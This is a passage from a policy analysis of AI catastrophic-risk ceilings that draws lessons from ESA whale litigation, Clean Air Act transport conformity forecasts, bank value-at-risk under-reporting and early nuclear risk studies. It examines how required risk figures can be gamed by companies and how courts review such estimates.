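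The Service said that it was leaning towards caution. Where the data allowed a range, it generally chose the value that implied a higher risk to the species, and it acknowledged that its projections "very likely overestimate" the chance of decline. It still approved the fishery, but only because it had also committed to cutting entanglements to near zero by 2030. The first set of restrictions would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years, and they sued.

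Only two deaths were traced to the United States, so almost the whole estimate depended on the Service's decision to assign 50% of the rest to US fisheries. Assigning a quarter instead would have roughly halved the figure of 46. Ginsburg doubted the 50% share because most of the traceable deaths had occurred in Canada and the whales had been moving north. Canada had also done little before 2017 to look for dead whales in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, so Canada's share may have been higher still. He acknowledged that the bias could run the other way.

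He also called the estimate of 46 a "staggering departure" from the two documented deaths. That comparison is unfair to the Service because two counted only the proven cases, and most cases in the data could not be proved. It was a minimum, not a competing estimate.

### "Likely" as a statistical instruction

Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that the Service had broken the law by favouring pessimistic values as a general policy, but did not decide whether 46 was too high. The statute's test is what is "likely", which he read as more likely than not, and it requires the best available data, not the most pessimistic. Until 1979 the statute had banned jeopardising a species altogether, and the Supreme Court had stopped work on a $100 million dam to protect a small fish. Congress then added the word "likely" to soften the ban. Ginsburg quoted *Robertson*'s warning about highly speculative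 harms and added that Congress says so when it wants caution, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

He also pointed out that both sides have worst cases. If new fishing gear doesn't work, officials might close the fishery and destroy thousands of jobs. An assumption that favours one protected species can also harm another.

A further statistical objection to the Service's method is that pessimistic inputs compound, so readers cannot easily tell how cautious the result is. Suppose a model multiplies three independent, lognormal inputs, and an official sets each one at its 95th percentile, which is three times its median. The result is 27 times the median of the product, although the product's own 95th percentile is only 6.7 times its median. An official who wanted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the harm would instead have a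 chance of about 1 in 450. It would have been clearer to carry the uncertainty through the model and be cautious once, at the end.

Ginsburg left room for something like this. The Service had to "resolve or characterize" the uncertainty with accepted scientific methods, and courts would defer to predictions made that way. He did not say whether the Service should report a mean, a median or a range. If it could not make a reasoned prediction, its own regulations required it to disregard the effect as not reasonably certain to occur. That fallback also leans, in the fishery's favour, because disregarding a possible harm means counting it as zero, as the NRC did.

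The court cancelled the Service's opinion for the two fisheries but left the restrictions in force while the agency reconsidered them. The ruling had little immediate effect because Congress had already passed a law deeming the existing restrictions sufficient until the end of 2028.

### The critics' reply

The ruling's critics rely on what Congress said in 1979. The conference report on the amendment that added "likely" stated that the new language "continues to give the benefit of the doubt to the species" and that the agency proposing an action still had to show that the action would not violate the Act. The critics argue that the same legislators who softened the ban explained how officials should handle doubt, and that the court ignored them. *Turning Tides*, a law review article, argues that the decision restricts the Act's power to protect endangered species and rules out predictive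 models for judging whether a species is in jeopardy.

Ginsburg answered that Congress votes on bills, not on the reports that accompany them, and that no appeals court had ever based a decision on this sentence. The Service had also insisted that Congress left it no choice, and a court cannot defer to a policy judgement that an agency denies making. Only a few years earlier, the Service had said that nothing in the Act required worst-case assumptions, and it did not explain the change.

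The critics are probably right that the 1979 Congress wanted to give species the benefit of the doubt. But the sentence they quote supports a burden of proof at least as well as it supports pessimistic estimates. Officials could have made their best estimate and then refused to approve the fishery unless the evidence showed it was safe enough. That approach would also have needed support in the statute's text, but it would not have distorted the estimate. The claim about predictive models goes too far, because the court objected to the presumption behind the Service's model, not to modelling itself.

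In *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, the lawyer Bosshardt reads the case broadly, as holding that agencies generally may not presume harm from uncertain effects unless a statute expressly says so. An article from the law firm Perkins Coie notes that the case can also be read more narrowly, as a ruling on the text and history of one section of one Act. The narrow reading is safer for now, because the Supreme Court had counted the NRC's deliberate overestimates in the agency's favour, and Ginsburg did not say, and could not have said, that this was no longer the law.

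### Who decides after *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

When Ginsburg wrote, courts were still supposed to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Agencies keep more freedom where a statute gives them a choice of policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, courts still review those choices under the lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which means they uphold a reasonable decision even if they disagree with it.

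A year later the Court strengthened deference on predictions in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Kavanaugh, 2025). A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate and cancelled the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed. Citing *Baltimore Gas*, Kavanaugh wrote that courts must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes speculative, predictive or scientific judgements. Even a flawed impact statement need not undo a project's approval unless there is reason to think that a better one would have changed the agency's decision.

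Kavanaugh used the word "detailed" to show which questions courts decide and which they leave to agencies. The statute requires a detailed impact statement. Courts decide what "detailed" means, and the agency decides which details a given statement needs. Similarly, for a risk estimate, a court decides whether the statute requires a mean, a median or an upper bound, and the agency's experts work out the value.

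The line between law and fact may be hard to draw in practice. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that most decisions about impact statements mix the two, and that at one point the majority seemed to defer to an agency even on the limits of its own legal authority. That is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, is also sceptical of the Court's sudden enthusiasm for deference. The case did not test how far that deference goes, because the majority thought the question was "not close" and the three other participating justices reached the same result on different grounds.

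*Seven County* also relied heavily on the fact that the National Environmental Policy Act requires only a report. A law that banned AI models above a certain level of risk would impose a substantive limit, as the Endangered Species Act does. A regulator applying it could still expect deference on scientific predictions, but probably not the extra latitude that Kavanaugh gave agencies over the scope and detail of impact statements.

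### What a court could do with an AI ceiling

Suppose a federal law said that the yearly probability of a catastrophe from an AI model must not exceed 2 in 10,000, and the regulator had the estimate used earlier, with a median of 1 in 10,000, a mean of 2.7 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 10 in 10,000. If the regulator blocked the model because of the 95th percentile, the developer could cite *Maine Lobstermen's* and argue that Congress had asked for the probability, not a pessimistic bound on it. If the regulator approved the model because of the median, opponents could argue that "the probability" means the mean, which is above the limit. In either case, a judge would have to decide which statistic the law meant, and different judges could decide differently.

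Ordinary words would be worse, because a law against releasing models "likely" to cause a catastrophe would, on Ginsburg's reading, allow a model with a 40% chance of causing one. "Reasonably certain" would allow even riskier models. Legislators who want regulators to act on smaller chances would have to write that into the statute, either as a number or as an instruction to leave a margin for error. They could instead expressly give the regulator the power to choose the statistic. After *Loper Bright*, an express grant of that power would be much safer than leaving the statute silent and hoping courts accept the regulator's choice.

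The phrase "foreseeable and material" in the California, New York and Illinois laws also leaves open who should benefit from doubt. State courts will interpret it, and federal rules on deference do not bind those courts when they review state agencies.

### When the estimate belongs to the company

In both the nuclear and the whale cases, judges were reviewing a government agency's estimate. But if California's attorney general accuses a developer of making a false statement about catastrophic risk, the court has no reason to defer to the developer as it would to an expert agency chosen by Congress. A developer that entered a zero for some danger could fairly claim the law's protection for reasonable, good-faith statements if it had published its doubts. Its position would be much weaker if it had kept them in internal emails.

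The company also has less reason to lean towards caution than the Fisheries Service did. A developer that promised to stay below a ceiling and then reported a pessimistic figure above it would be providing evidence that it had broken its own framework, but it is unlikely to be prosecuted for reporting an honest median just below the ceiling.

Under a licensing system, the developer would produce the estimate, the regulator would accept or reject it, and a court would review only the regulator's decision. The court could then defer to the developer's figure because the regulator had accepted it, even though no court would have deferred to the developer directly. Much would also depend on the public record. The NRC's zero survived judicial review because the agency had held hearings, published its doubts and explained why it thought they did not matter. Under the unpublished federal framework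 for testing AI models, officials could accept a developer's zero and outsiders might never learn that there was a figure to challenge.

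## What happened when transport plans had to forecast emissions below a ceiling?

Regional transport planners in the United States have much less freedom to decide what their figures mean than the officials in the nuclear and whale cases had. Under the Clean Air Act, they must forecast the pollution that future traffic will cause, and they cannot adopt a plan if the forecast is above a fixed ceiling. This requirement is called conformity, but it is unrelated to conformity assessment in EU product law. The Clean Air Act requirement is one of the closest parallels to a rule that would require AI developers to keep an estimated probability of catastrophe under a limit.

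### From a population forecast to a pass or fail

Congress introduced conformity in 1977 and made it much stricter in 1990, according to the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Transportation Conformity*. *Uncertainty in Travel and Emissions Models* (Rodier, 2000) explains that regions had missed their air quality targets because driving grew faster than expected during the 1980s.

A state with polluted air must write a plan for meeting the national standards. The plan includes an emissions budget, which is the most that a region's vehicles may emit in a given year. The regional planning agency then has to show that its transport plan fits the budget:

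1. The agency forecasts how many people and jobs the region will have, and where they will be.
2. It runs a travel model, which converts these numbers into trips and estimates where people will go, how they will travel and which roads they will take. The output is the volume and speed of traffic on each road.
3. It feeds the traffic into an emissions model, which applies pollution rates that depend on factors such as speed and temperature.
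4. It adds up the emissions of each pollutant and compares the total with the budget.

The plan passes if its forecast emissions are "less than or equal to" the budget (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). It must pass for every pollutant that has a budget and for several years, usually including the plan's last year, which may be twenty years away. The agency must "demonstrate" that emissions will stay within the budget, but the rule does not specify how confident the agency has to be. A forecast of 99.9% of the budget passes whether the likely error is 1% or 30%.

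*Limitations on certain Federal assistance*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the agency to use the most recent estimates of population, employment, travel and congestion. These estimates are the main inputs to the emissions forecast, and the agency, which wants to build the roads, usually makes them itself. The agency must publish its key assumptions so that other agencies and the public can comment on them.

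EPA chooses the emissions model. When it issues a new one, planners have between three months and two years to switch. The length of this grace period depends partly on how much replanning the new model is likely to cause, since switching models can push a region over its emissions budget even if nothing changes on the roads.

In the smoggier regions that do not have a budget yet, the agency runs the same models with and without the plan, and emissions must be lower with it. Emissions with the plan must also be lower than in a past year "by any nonzero amount". Many model errors affect both runs equally, so they largely cancel out when the agency compares the two. They cancel much less when it compares one forecast with a fixed budget.

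### What a region loses if it fails

Federal agencies cannot fund or approve a transport plan that does not conform, and the regional agency cannot adopt it. A region that misses a deadline for showing conformity has twelve months to correct the problem. If it doesn't, its plan lapses and most new road projects stop.

Federal money made up about 30% of US road spending when Rodier was writing, but a region can't avoid the rule by paying for a road itself. An agency that receives federal transport funds may not approve a major project outside a conforming plan, "regardless of funding source" (text reproduced by J. J. Keller, 2022).

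EPA tried to soften these consequences in 1997 by allowing some projects to go ahead without a conforming plan. Judge Tatel, writing for a federal appeals court in March 1999, held that this violated the Act. Federal officials then told regions that a project could continue during a lapse if its construction funds were already committed, according to FHWA's *Revised Guidance for Implementing the March 1999 Circuit Court Decision* (2002).

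By 2000, lapses had seriously delayed highway projects in Charlotte, Atlanta and New Jersey. A forecast slightly over the budget has the same legal effect as one 20% over, so planners near the limit have a strong reason to find a small reduction.

### The Bay Area lawsuit

Environmental groups challenged the forecasts in court before the 1990 law took effect. Citizens for a Better Environment and the Sierra Club sued the agencies responsible for the San Francisco Bay Area's air quality plan. The Sierra Club's case concerned transport, and its main target was the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, then a national leader in planning methods.

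The groups said that the region had missed the pollution cuts in its plan and that the Commission had not carried out measures to reduce traffic. They also criticized the Commission's models. Planners designed new freeways to serve the development they expected, but the Commission's forecasts left out how the freeways themselves would change where people lived and worked.

The agencies replied that the air quality plan was advisory and needed flexibility, but the court treated it as a set of fairly firm commitments. The court ordered the agencies to carry out every measure in the plan and to adopt more when it became clear that the region would miss the standards. It also found the Commission's method of checking conformity inadequate, so the Commission had to delay some projects and postpone decisions on any major new ones until it had a better method.

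Much of the argument was about whether new roads create traffic. Peter Stopher, the Sierra Club's expert, thought congestion was making people skip trips or combine several into one, so a new road would lead to extra driving. Greig Harvey, the Commission's expert, thought drivers on a new highway would mostly have switched from other routes, times of day or destinations. A wider road could reduce pollution by replacing stop-and-go traffic with a steady flow, but the extra trips Stopher expected could cancel that benefit.

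The court found that nobody had shown that highways make a region grow more than it otherwise would, but it accepted that they can change where the growth happens. The Commission had to include this effect in its analysis. The parties settled after about two more years of legal dispute, and the Commission agreed to change its procedures. The planners developed new analytical techniques, but the Commission still insisted that building highways would not increase air pollution.

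The Bay Area met the ozone and carbon monoxide standards in 1995, although the distance people drove had grown about two and a half times since 1965. This does not show which expert was right, because cleaner cars could have outweighed any extra traffic.

The Transportation Research Board, a national research body, appointed 16 experts to determine whether wider highways generally improve or worsen air quality. They reported in 1995 but did not reach a definite answer. According to Rodier, they doubted that typical highway expansions would reshape built-up areas, partly because those areas already had extensive roads and long-lasting buildings.

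### How a model can miss the traffic a road creates

Later research supported Stopher's view that new roads bring extra driving. The studies reviewed in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2007), which Rodier also wrote, suggest that a 10% increase in road space increases driving by 3% to 10% in the long run.

A travel model can easily miss the extra driving that a new road causes. It estimates travel times in its last step, when it assigns cars to roads. Unless the modeller feeds those times back into the earlier steps, the simulated drivers choose their destinations as if the new road did not exist. When researchers removed this feedback from a model of Salt Lake City, it missed 85% of the extra driving caused by a new highway. In one model of Sacramento the shortfall was 102%, so the model forecast slightly less driving with the highway than without it. An agency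 could therefore make a polluting road look harmless by leaving out this feedback, perhaps without realising it.

Federal rules now require the feedback in large urban areas with serious ozone or carbon monoxide pollution. *Procedures for determining regional transportation-related emissions* (eCFR) also requires these areas' forecasts to use development patterns consistent with the roads they plan to build. The Sierra Club had criticised the Bay Area's planners on the same point. Smaller or cleaner regions may use simpler methods, such as extrapolating past growth in traffic, unless they were already using the better ones.

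### Sacramento's margin of 0.04 tons

In 1999 the Sacramento region passed its test for nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog, by 0.04 tons out of 77.87 tons a day, a margin of about 0.05%. Rodier cites some transport professionals who believed the best methods of the time could forecast emissions to within 15% to 30%, and says even that view is perhaps optimistic.

A margin this small is almost no evidence that the region was under its budget. If forecasts fall within 15% of the true figure 95% of the time and are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that true emissions were above the budget was just under 50%. Even if forecasts were accurate to within 1%, the chance would still have been about 46%.

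The forecast for 1999 was also unusually short-range, because the regional council published it in June of that year. Rodier and Robert Johnston, a professor at the University of California, Davis, studied the forecasts for 2005 and 2015, which depended much more on population growth. They wanted to know whether plausible errors in the inputs could turn a pass into a failure.

The researchers first compared population projections for California's counties, made from 1960 onwards, with what later happened. The errors in the projected yearly growth rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the state projected growth of 2% a year, the true rate would be between 1% and 3% about two-thirds of the time. They then reran the region's travel and emissions models with population and job growth up to two percentage points higher or lower than the official projection.

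If growth were one percentage point a year faster than projected, nitrogen oxide emissions in 2005 would be 6.0% higher. If it were 1.5 points faster, they would be 9.1% higher. The region's 1996 transport plan left room for emissions to rise by 6.9% before they reached the 2005 budget, so the 1.5-point error would put them over it. The 1999 plan left room for a rise of only 2.8%.

*Uncertain socioeconomic projections used in travel demand and emissions models* (2002), the journal version of Rodier's thesis, puts the chance that the region would exceed its emissions ceiling in 2005 at about 16%. The thesis gave about 32% because it counted growth more than one standard deviation from the projection in either direction. Only faster growth should count, since slower growth would reduce emissions. The journal version also halves the figure for 2015, from 5% to 2.5%.

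Even the 16% figure is approximate, because the region's budget did not lie exactly one standard deviation away. Interpolating between the simulated results gives a separate estimate for each plan, assuming growth errors follow a bell curve centred on the official projection.

| Forecast year | Transport plan | Rise in emissions that would reach the budget | Extra growth needed, in points a year | Chance of exceeding the budget |
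|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1996 | 6.9% | 1.15 | 13% |
| 2005 | 1999 | 2.8% | 0.48 | 31% |
| 2015 | 1996 | 27.3% | 2.1 | 2% |
| 2015 | 1999 | 17.5% | 1.4 | 9% |

The mistaken 32% happens to be about right for the 1999 plan. The estimates for that plan are only approximate, because the region had updated its travel model by then and Rodier's simulations used the older version. The chance of failure is lower in 2015 than in 2005, even though the 2015 forecast is less certain, because the plans' forecast emissions were much further below the 2015 budget.

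### How far to trust the Sacramento result

The study probably overstates the error in population growth because it applied the typical error for a single county to the whole region, although errors in different counties may partly cancel out. But it also left out most other sources of error, including mistakes in the travel and emissions models. It is therefore better evidence that ordinary errors could reverse the result than of the exact probability that they would.

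The official projection of population growth was also lower than some others. The regional council expected 2.0% a year to 2005, while the state's finance department and an independent forecaster both expected 2.4%. Using the higher rate for population and jobs would have added about 2.3% to forecast nitrogen oxide emissions, taking up most of the margin below the ceiling in the 1999 plan. There is no sign that the council chose a low figure to stay under the ceiling, and its projection for 2015 matched the state's.

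Rodier also varied household income and fuel prices, and neither changed nitrogen oxide emissions by more than 0.4%. However, the region's travel model hardly responds to costs, so it could not have shown a large effect. In a second Sacramento model, which also simulates where people and businesses locate, plausible fuel prices changed emissions by −7% to +8%.

In the second model, a population error of two standard deviations raised emissions by about 7% over twenty years, compared with 26% in the region's official model. The 2015 result would have looked safe with the second model. The two tests may not have applied the error in exactly the same way, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of population forecast.

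Some other regions had a larger margin below their emissions ceilings. Rodier describes a 1997 study of San Diego and Fresno that found emissions would stay below the target levels even if the population grew much faster than projected, because cleaner fuels and vehicles would more than offset the extra traffic.

### How accurate are travel forecasts?

The most direct check on a regional forecast also comes from Sacramento. Rodier used the region's 1991 travel model and planners' projections from that time to forecast travel in 2000, then compared the forecast with what happened. The model overestimated the distance driven by 11.5% and the hours lost to congestion by 38%. About half of the distance error came from the population and job projections and half from the model.

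Overestimating traffic errs on the side of caution in a conformity test, because it usually means overestimating pollution too. But if an agency uses the same forecast to decide whether to build new highways, it will also exaggerate the need for them.

Forecasts for individual projects are often worse. The Mineta review describes a study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues of 183 road and 27 rail projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. First-year traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20% on half of the roads and by more than 40% on a quarter. On average, road traffic was about 10% higher than forecast. Rail forecasts were too high by about 65% on average. Forecasters did not become more accurate over the three decades.

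An overestimate on one road can offset an underestimate on another, so these figures do not translate directly into errors in a regional total. Researchers have also estimated the total error by varying many inputs at once. The standard deviation of the distance driven was about 24% in a model of the Dallas–Fort Worth area, and 38% at peak hours in Austin. A similar exercise in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, gave only 1%, but it varied only a few selected inputs. An agency that had to report its own margin of error could make it look small by testing few of its assumptions.

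On this evidence, long-range forecasts from that period seem to have been accurate to within about 15% to 30%. The Mineta review is nearly two decades old, and newer models may do better. Even the old models were far more precise than the ransomware estimate, which has a 200-fold range.

### Did planners adjust their models to pass?

In early 2006, researchers for the Mineta review interviewed ten modelling experts and promised not to name them. One said that most regional planning agencies treated modelling as a formality and would adjust a model that gave an unwelcome answer, for example to show conformity and secure transport funds. The review also records a concern that consultants for advocacy groups could manipulate results in the other direction. Almost all the experts said that agencies too often used models to justify decisions they had already made.

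This is informed testimony, but it includes no names, regions or altered figures. The study of rail projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues is more specific. When they asked planners and researchers why the forecasts had been wrong, about a quarter of the reasons given were deliberate slanting. Rail promoters wanted high forecasts to win approval, whereas a region facing a conformity test wants low ones. The study therefore shows that some forecasters distort their results under pressure, but not how often they did so to meet an emissions budget.

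Results just under the limit do not prove manipulation either. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote in *“Monkeywrench” Lawsuits Attack Transportation Planning* (2005) that many agencies design their plans "to just meet their budgets". They can do this honestly by adding roads until forecast emissions almost reach the limit, or by dropping projects until emissions fall below it.

Honest revision can still bias the forecasts. An agency whose first forecast is over the budget will look hard for mistakes that made it too high. If the first forecast passes, the agency has little reason to look for mistakes that made it too low. Even if every correction is valid, the published forecasts will tend to be too low. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they usually see only the final version.

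When a state expects its total emissions to be lower than the standard requires, the rules do stop planners from claiming the surplus for vehicles unless the state's plan specifies its size and allows them to use it, according to the text on FindLaw. If the state does release the surplus, the region gets a larger budget but loses a margin that could have absorbed a forecasting error.

Agencies are also unlikely to be embarrassed by a poor forecast. Large regions with serious pollution must check their travel models against traffic counts from the past ten years, but this tests whether a model can reproduce past traffic. The rule does not require them to check old forecasts. One of the interviewed experts said that nobody does, because the forecasts usually extend beyond the end of a planner's career.

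### The single total still decides

The federal modelling rule was still in force in August 2026, with its text unchanged since 2004. It specifies in detail how large regions must model traffic, but it does not require an error range. Planners still have to show conformity to every applicable emissions budget. A region must therefore pass a separate test for each pollutant and year, and a single total still decides each test.

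Ploch (2014), who worked for the Texas transport department, called this a "bright line" analysis in *Characterizing Uncertainty in Transportation Air Quality Modeling*. Ploch proposed spending $500,000 to $750,000 to measure the error in the whole chain of models, and noted that the rules had no provision for a region to pass because of an uncertainty range if its point estimate was too high.

Rodier used the same uncertainty to argue for more caution. She wanted regions with thin margins to reconsider new highways, and all regions to publish the chance that they would exceed their budgets. To be 95% sure of meeting its 2005 budget, allowing only for errors in population and job growth, Sacramento would have needed room for emissions to rise by about 10%, and neither of its plans had that much. Under a rule that resolved uncertainty in planners' favour, both plans could have exceeded the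 budget by several per cent and still been approved.

Adding a range would therefore settle nothing unless EPA also decided whether uncertainty should count for or against a plan. Rodier asked EPA to define how much certainty an agency needs to "demonstrate" conformity. The courts faced the same question over the whale estimates, though there the word "likely" in the statute gave them some guidance.

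The required format also affects which models agencies use. Two of the experts interviewed in 2006 said the conformity process made it hard to use newer models that give a range of outcomes, such as TRANSIMS, a federally funded simulation of individual travellers. A planner who runs such a model several times may get some totals above the budget and some below, and the rule does not specify which to report.

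### Better models and a harsh line

The test improved the models. All ten experts named the 1990 law and its conformity rules as a major reason for progress, and some of the federal rule's requirements correct known faults. But the experts described the general state of modelling with words such as "dismal" and "primitive". One thought that many large agencies improved their models mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The rule seems to have improved poor models without making their forecasts accurate enough for the decisions that depend on them.

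The requirement also gave outsiders something specific to challenge. In Sacramento, the Sierra Club and two local groups argued that planners had taken too much credit for California's vehicle inspection programme. In Atlanta, the Sierra Club sued four times in three years, and one of the suits challenged 135 road projects. Beveridge & Diamond, which advised planners on how to defeat such cases, called them sabotage and complained that the Sacramento groups had asked the court to stop a bridge instead of fixing the inspection programme. Its advice was still good for the forecasts. It told agencies to put every important decision in writing and to leave a safety margin, because a dispute over a few tons could otherwise put a region over its budget.

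But because the margins were so thin, opponents could stop a road by finding a small error, even if the forecast also contained much larger errors in the opposite direction. Rodier notes that the transport plans regions considered typically changed emissions by less than 1% compared with building nothing. Many of the forecasts were therefore much too rough to show whether a plan would make the air better or worse, but they could still determine whether the region was allowed to build it.

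A strict limit is easier to defend when mistakes are small and correctable. If Sacramento's true emissions had been a ton over the budget, its air would have been slightly dirtier than planned. The region must normally repeat the test at least every four years with newer data, and in the meantime traffic counts and air monitors can show whether the forecasts are wrong. A developer that wrongly concluded its AI model was just under a ceiling for catastrophic risk might get no such warning, and the harm could be far too great to undo four years later.

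## When does a required number discipline the assessor, and when is it bent?

Transport planners had to forecast a quantity that others had defined for them, tons of a named pollutant per day in a given year. A company asked for "the probability of harm" also has to decide what counts as the harmful event, over what period, and on what evidence. Each of these choices can lower the figure without making anyone safer. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls it "risk hacking" when a company adopts whichever interpretation of risk suits it.

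Gasiola and colleagues examine the part of the EU AI Act that sorts AI systems into risk classes by use, not its separate duties for general-purpose models. A system that assists judges, for example, normally counts as high-risk. But Article 6(3) lets a company avoid most of the duties for high-risk systems by declaring that its own system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk under the Act in either the European Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

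### How the figure can fall while the risk stays the same

The easiest way to shrink a probability is to redefine the event. Suppose each conversation with a company's chatbot has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a serious injury, and users hold 2 million conversations a day, or 730 million a year. The company can truthfully report a risk of 1 in a billion per conversation, but the chance of at least one injury during the year is 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^730,000,000, or about 52%. With ten times as many users, it is 99.9%. To meet a yearly ceiling of 2 in 10,000, the company would have to reduce the risk per conversation to about 1 in 3.6 trillion.

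This calculation treats conversations as independent. If a few determined users caused most of the injuries, the injuries would cluster, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower, though the expected number would still be 0.73 a year.

The same choice can hide harms that are individually small. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. A platform that assesses one post at a time will find almost no risk, however much the effects add up over a year.

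A company can also settle on the event and then report a low percentile. The assessor in the earlier example had a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 5th percentile of 1 in 100,000, which is a twentieth of the ceiling. The company could defend reporting the 5th percentile as a way to avoid needless regulation, just as a cautious regulator could defend using the 95th.

The third method is to collect less data. Some statisticians estimate an event's probability by how often it occurs in the data, so an unrecorded event gets a probability of zero. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful. A company that reviews 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding none and reporting zero. A company that reviews a million will find about ten and report 1 in 100,000, so it looks more dangerous because it checked more carefully.

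Asking companies for the observed rate of harm discourages them from looking for it, while asking for an upper bound on the rate encourages them to look. After 1,000 conversations with no harm, a company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. After a million conversations with ten harms, that bound falls to about 1.7 in 100,000, even though the observed rate rises from zero to 1 in 100,000.

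Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would work well for the chatbot example, since a regulator who saw both 1 in a billion per conversation and 52% per year would be unlikely to miss the difference. It would help less with missing data, because every interpretation would rely on the same sparse records. They also argue from incentives and do not document a company that has manipulated its figures. Better evidence of manipulation comes from banks, which have reported their own risk to regulators for decades.

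### Value at risk

Regulators require large banks to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against their trading in shares, bonds and currencies. Under the international Basel rules, each bank uses its own model to estimate its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed only 1% of the time. The capital requirement for trading is at least three times the ten-day value at risk, so a bank that reports a lower figure can hold less capital.

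Regulators use backtesting to discourage banks from reporting low figures. They count the days in the past year when a bank lost more than its reported daily value at risk, which are called exceptions. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4. Banks outside the green zone also face closer scrutiny and higher compliance costs.

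The table shows how well this might work for a bank whose true ten-day value at risk is $100 million. It assumes that there are 250 trading days a year, that daily results follow a bell curve, and that the bank understates its daily and ten-day figures by the same proportion.

| Reported figure | Expected exceptions per year | Chance of staying in the green zone | Capital at a multiplier of 3 | Capital at a multiplier of 4 |
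|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5 | 89% | $300 million | $400 million |
| $90 million | 4.5 | 52% | $270 million | $360 million |
| $80 million | 7.8 | 11% | $240 million | $320 million |
| $70 million | 12.9 | 0.3% | $210 million | $280 million |

Backtesting would almost certainly catch a bank that understated its risk by 30%, but it would miss a 10% understatement about half the time. An honest bank would have an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. Even at the highest multiplier, a bank that reported $70 million would hold less capital than an honest bank at the lowest, so scrutiny and compliance costs would have to offset that advantage to deter understatement.

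### What banks did when capital was short

A bank that under-reports its risk can hold less capital now, but it risks a higher capital requirement later. Under-reporting is most attractive when the bank is short of capital, because raising money is then expensive and may be cheaper by the time regulators notice. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks behave this way, using 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013.

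A reckless bank should report a higher value at risk than a careful one, but if both figures are accurate, each bank should have exceptions on 1 trading day in 100, or 0.63 per quarter. The test therefore treats more exceptions than this as a sign that the reported figure was too low, however risky the bank.

The banks' risk estimates were much too high before the financial crisis and too low during it. The banks had only 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the crisis, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54, so a regulator who checked only that number would have concluded that the models were very well calibrated.

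The crisis alone could explain the jump, since markets moved far more than anyone's model predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average. The link was stronger for banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's share price did badly, and when the financial system was under stress.

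The banks with the worst models may also have lost the most capital, so the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones to separate poor modelling from deliberate under-reporting. A bank with five exceptions probably has much the same model as a bank with four, but it has already faced many of the consequences of leaving the green zone, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

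The researchers also found that a bank's value at risk, which should rise after markets become more volatile, rose less when the bank was short of capital. This suggests that banks used their choice of volatility assumptions to lower the figure. The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed a manager doing this, but poor modelling alone would explain the pattern only if it happened to coincide with low capital, the zone boundary and weak share prices.

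Banking was a favourable setting for a required number. Regulators had defined the statistic, estimates could be checked against outcomes every trading day, and banks were penalised automatically for too many errors. Even so, the figures became least reliable when regulators most needed them.

### Reactors and the first full risk assessment

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case, though it began badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes a 1960s attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. A contractor for the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, put it between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16 per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials recognised the numbers were absurd and left the wider study unpublished.

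Much of the error came from common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that affects both, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000. A plant has many backup systems, so wrongly assuming independence in each one can make the final figure far too low.

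In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission started again with a much larger project, led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, which took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The team used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate the chance that a system would fail, they used fault trees, which trace its failure back to pumps, valves and human errors. Engineers had failure records for many of these parts, even though no commercial plant of this kind had ever melted its fuel.

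The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. According to its executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people in a single accident. The summary acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but considered it unlikely that the team had missed one that would significantly change the total.

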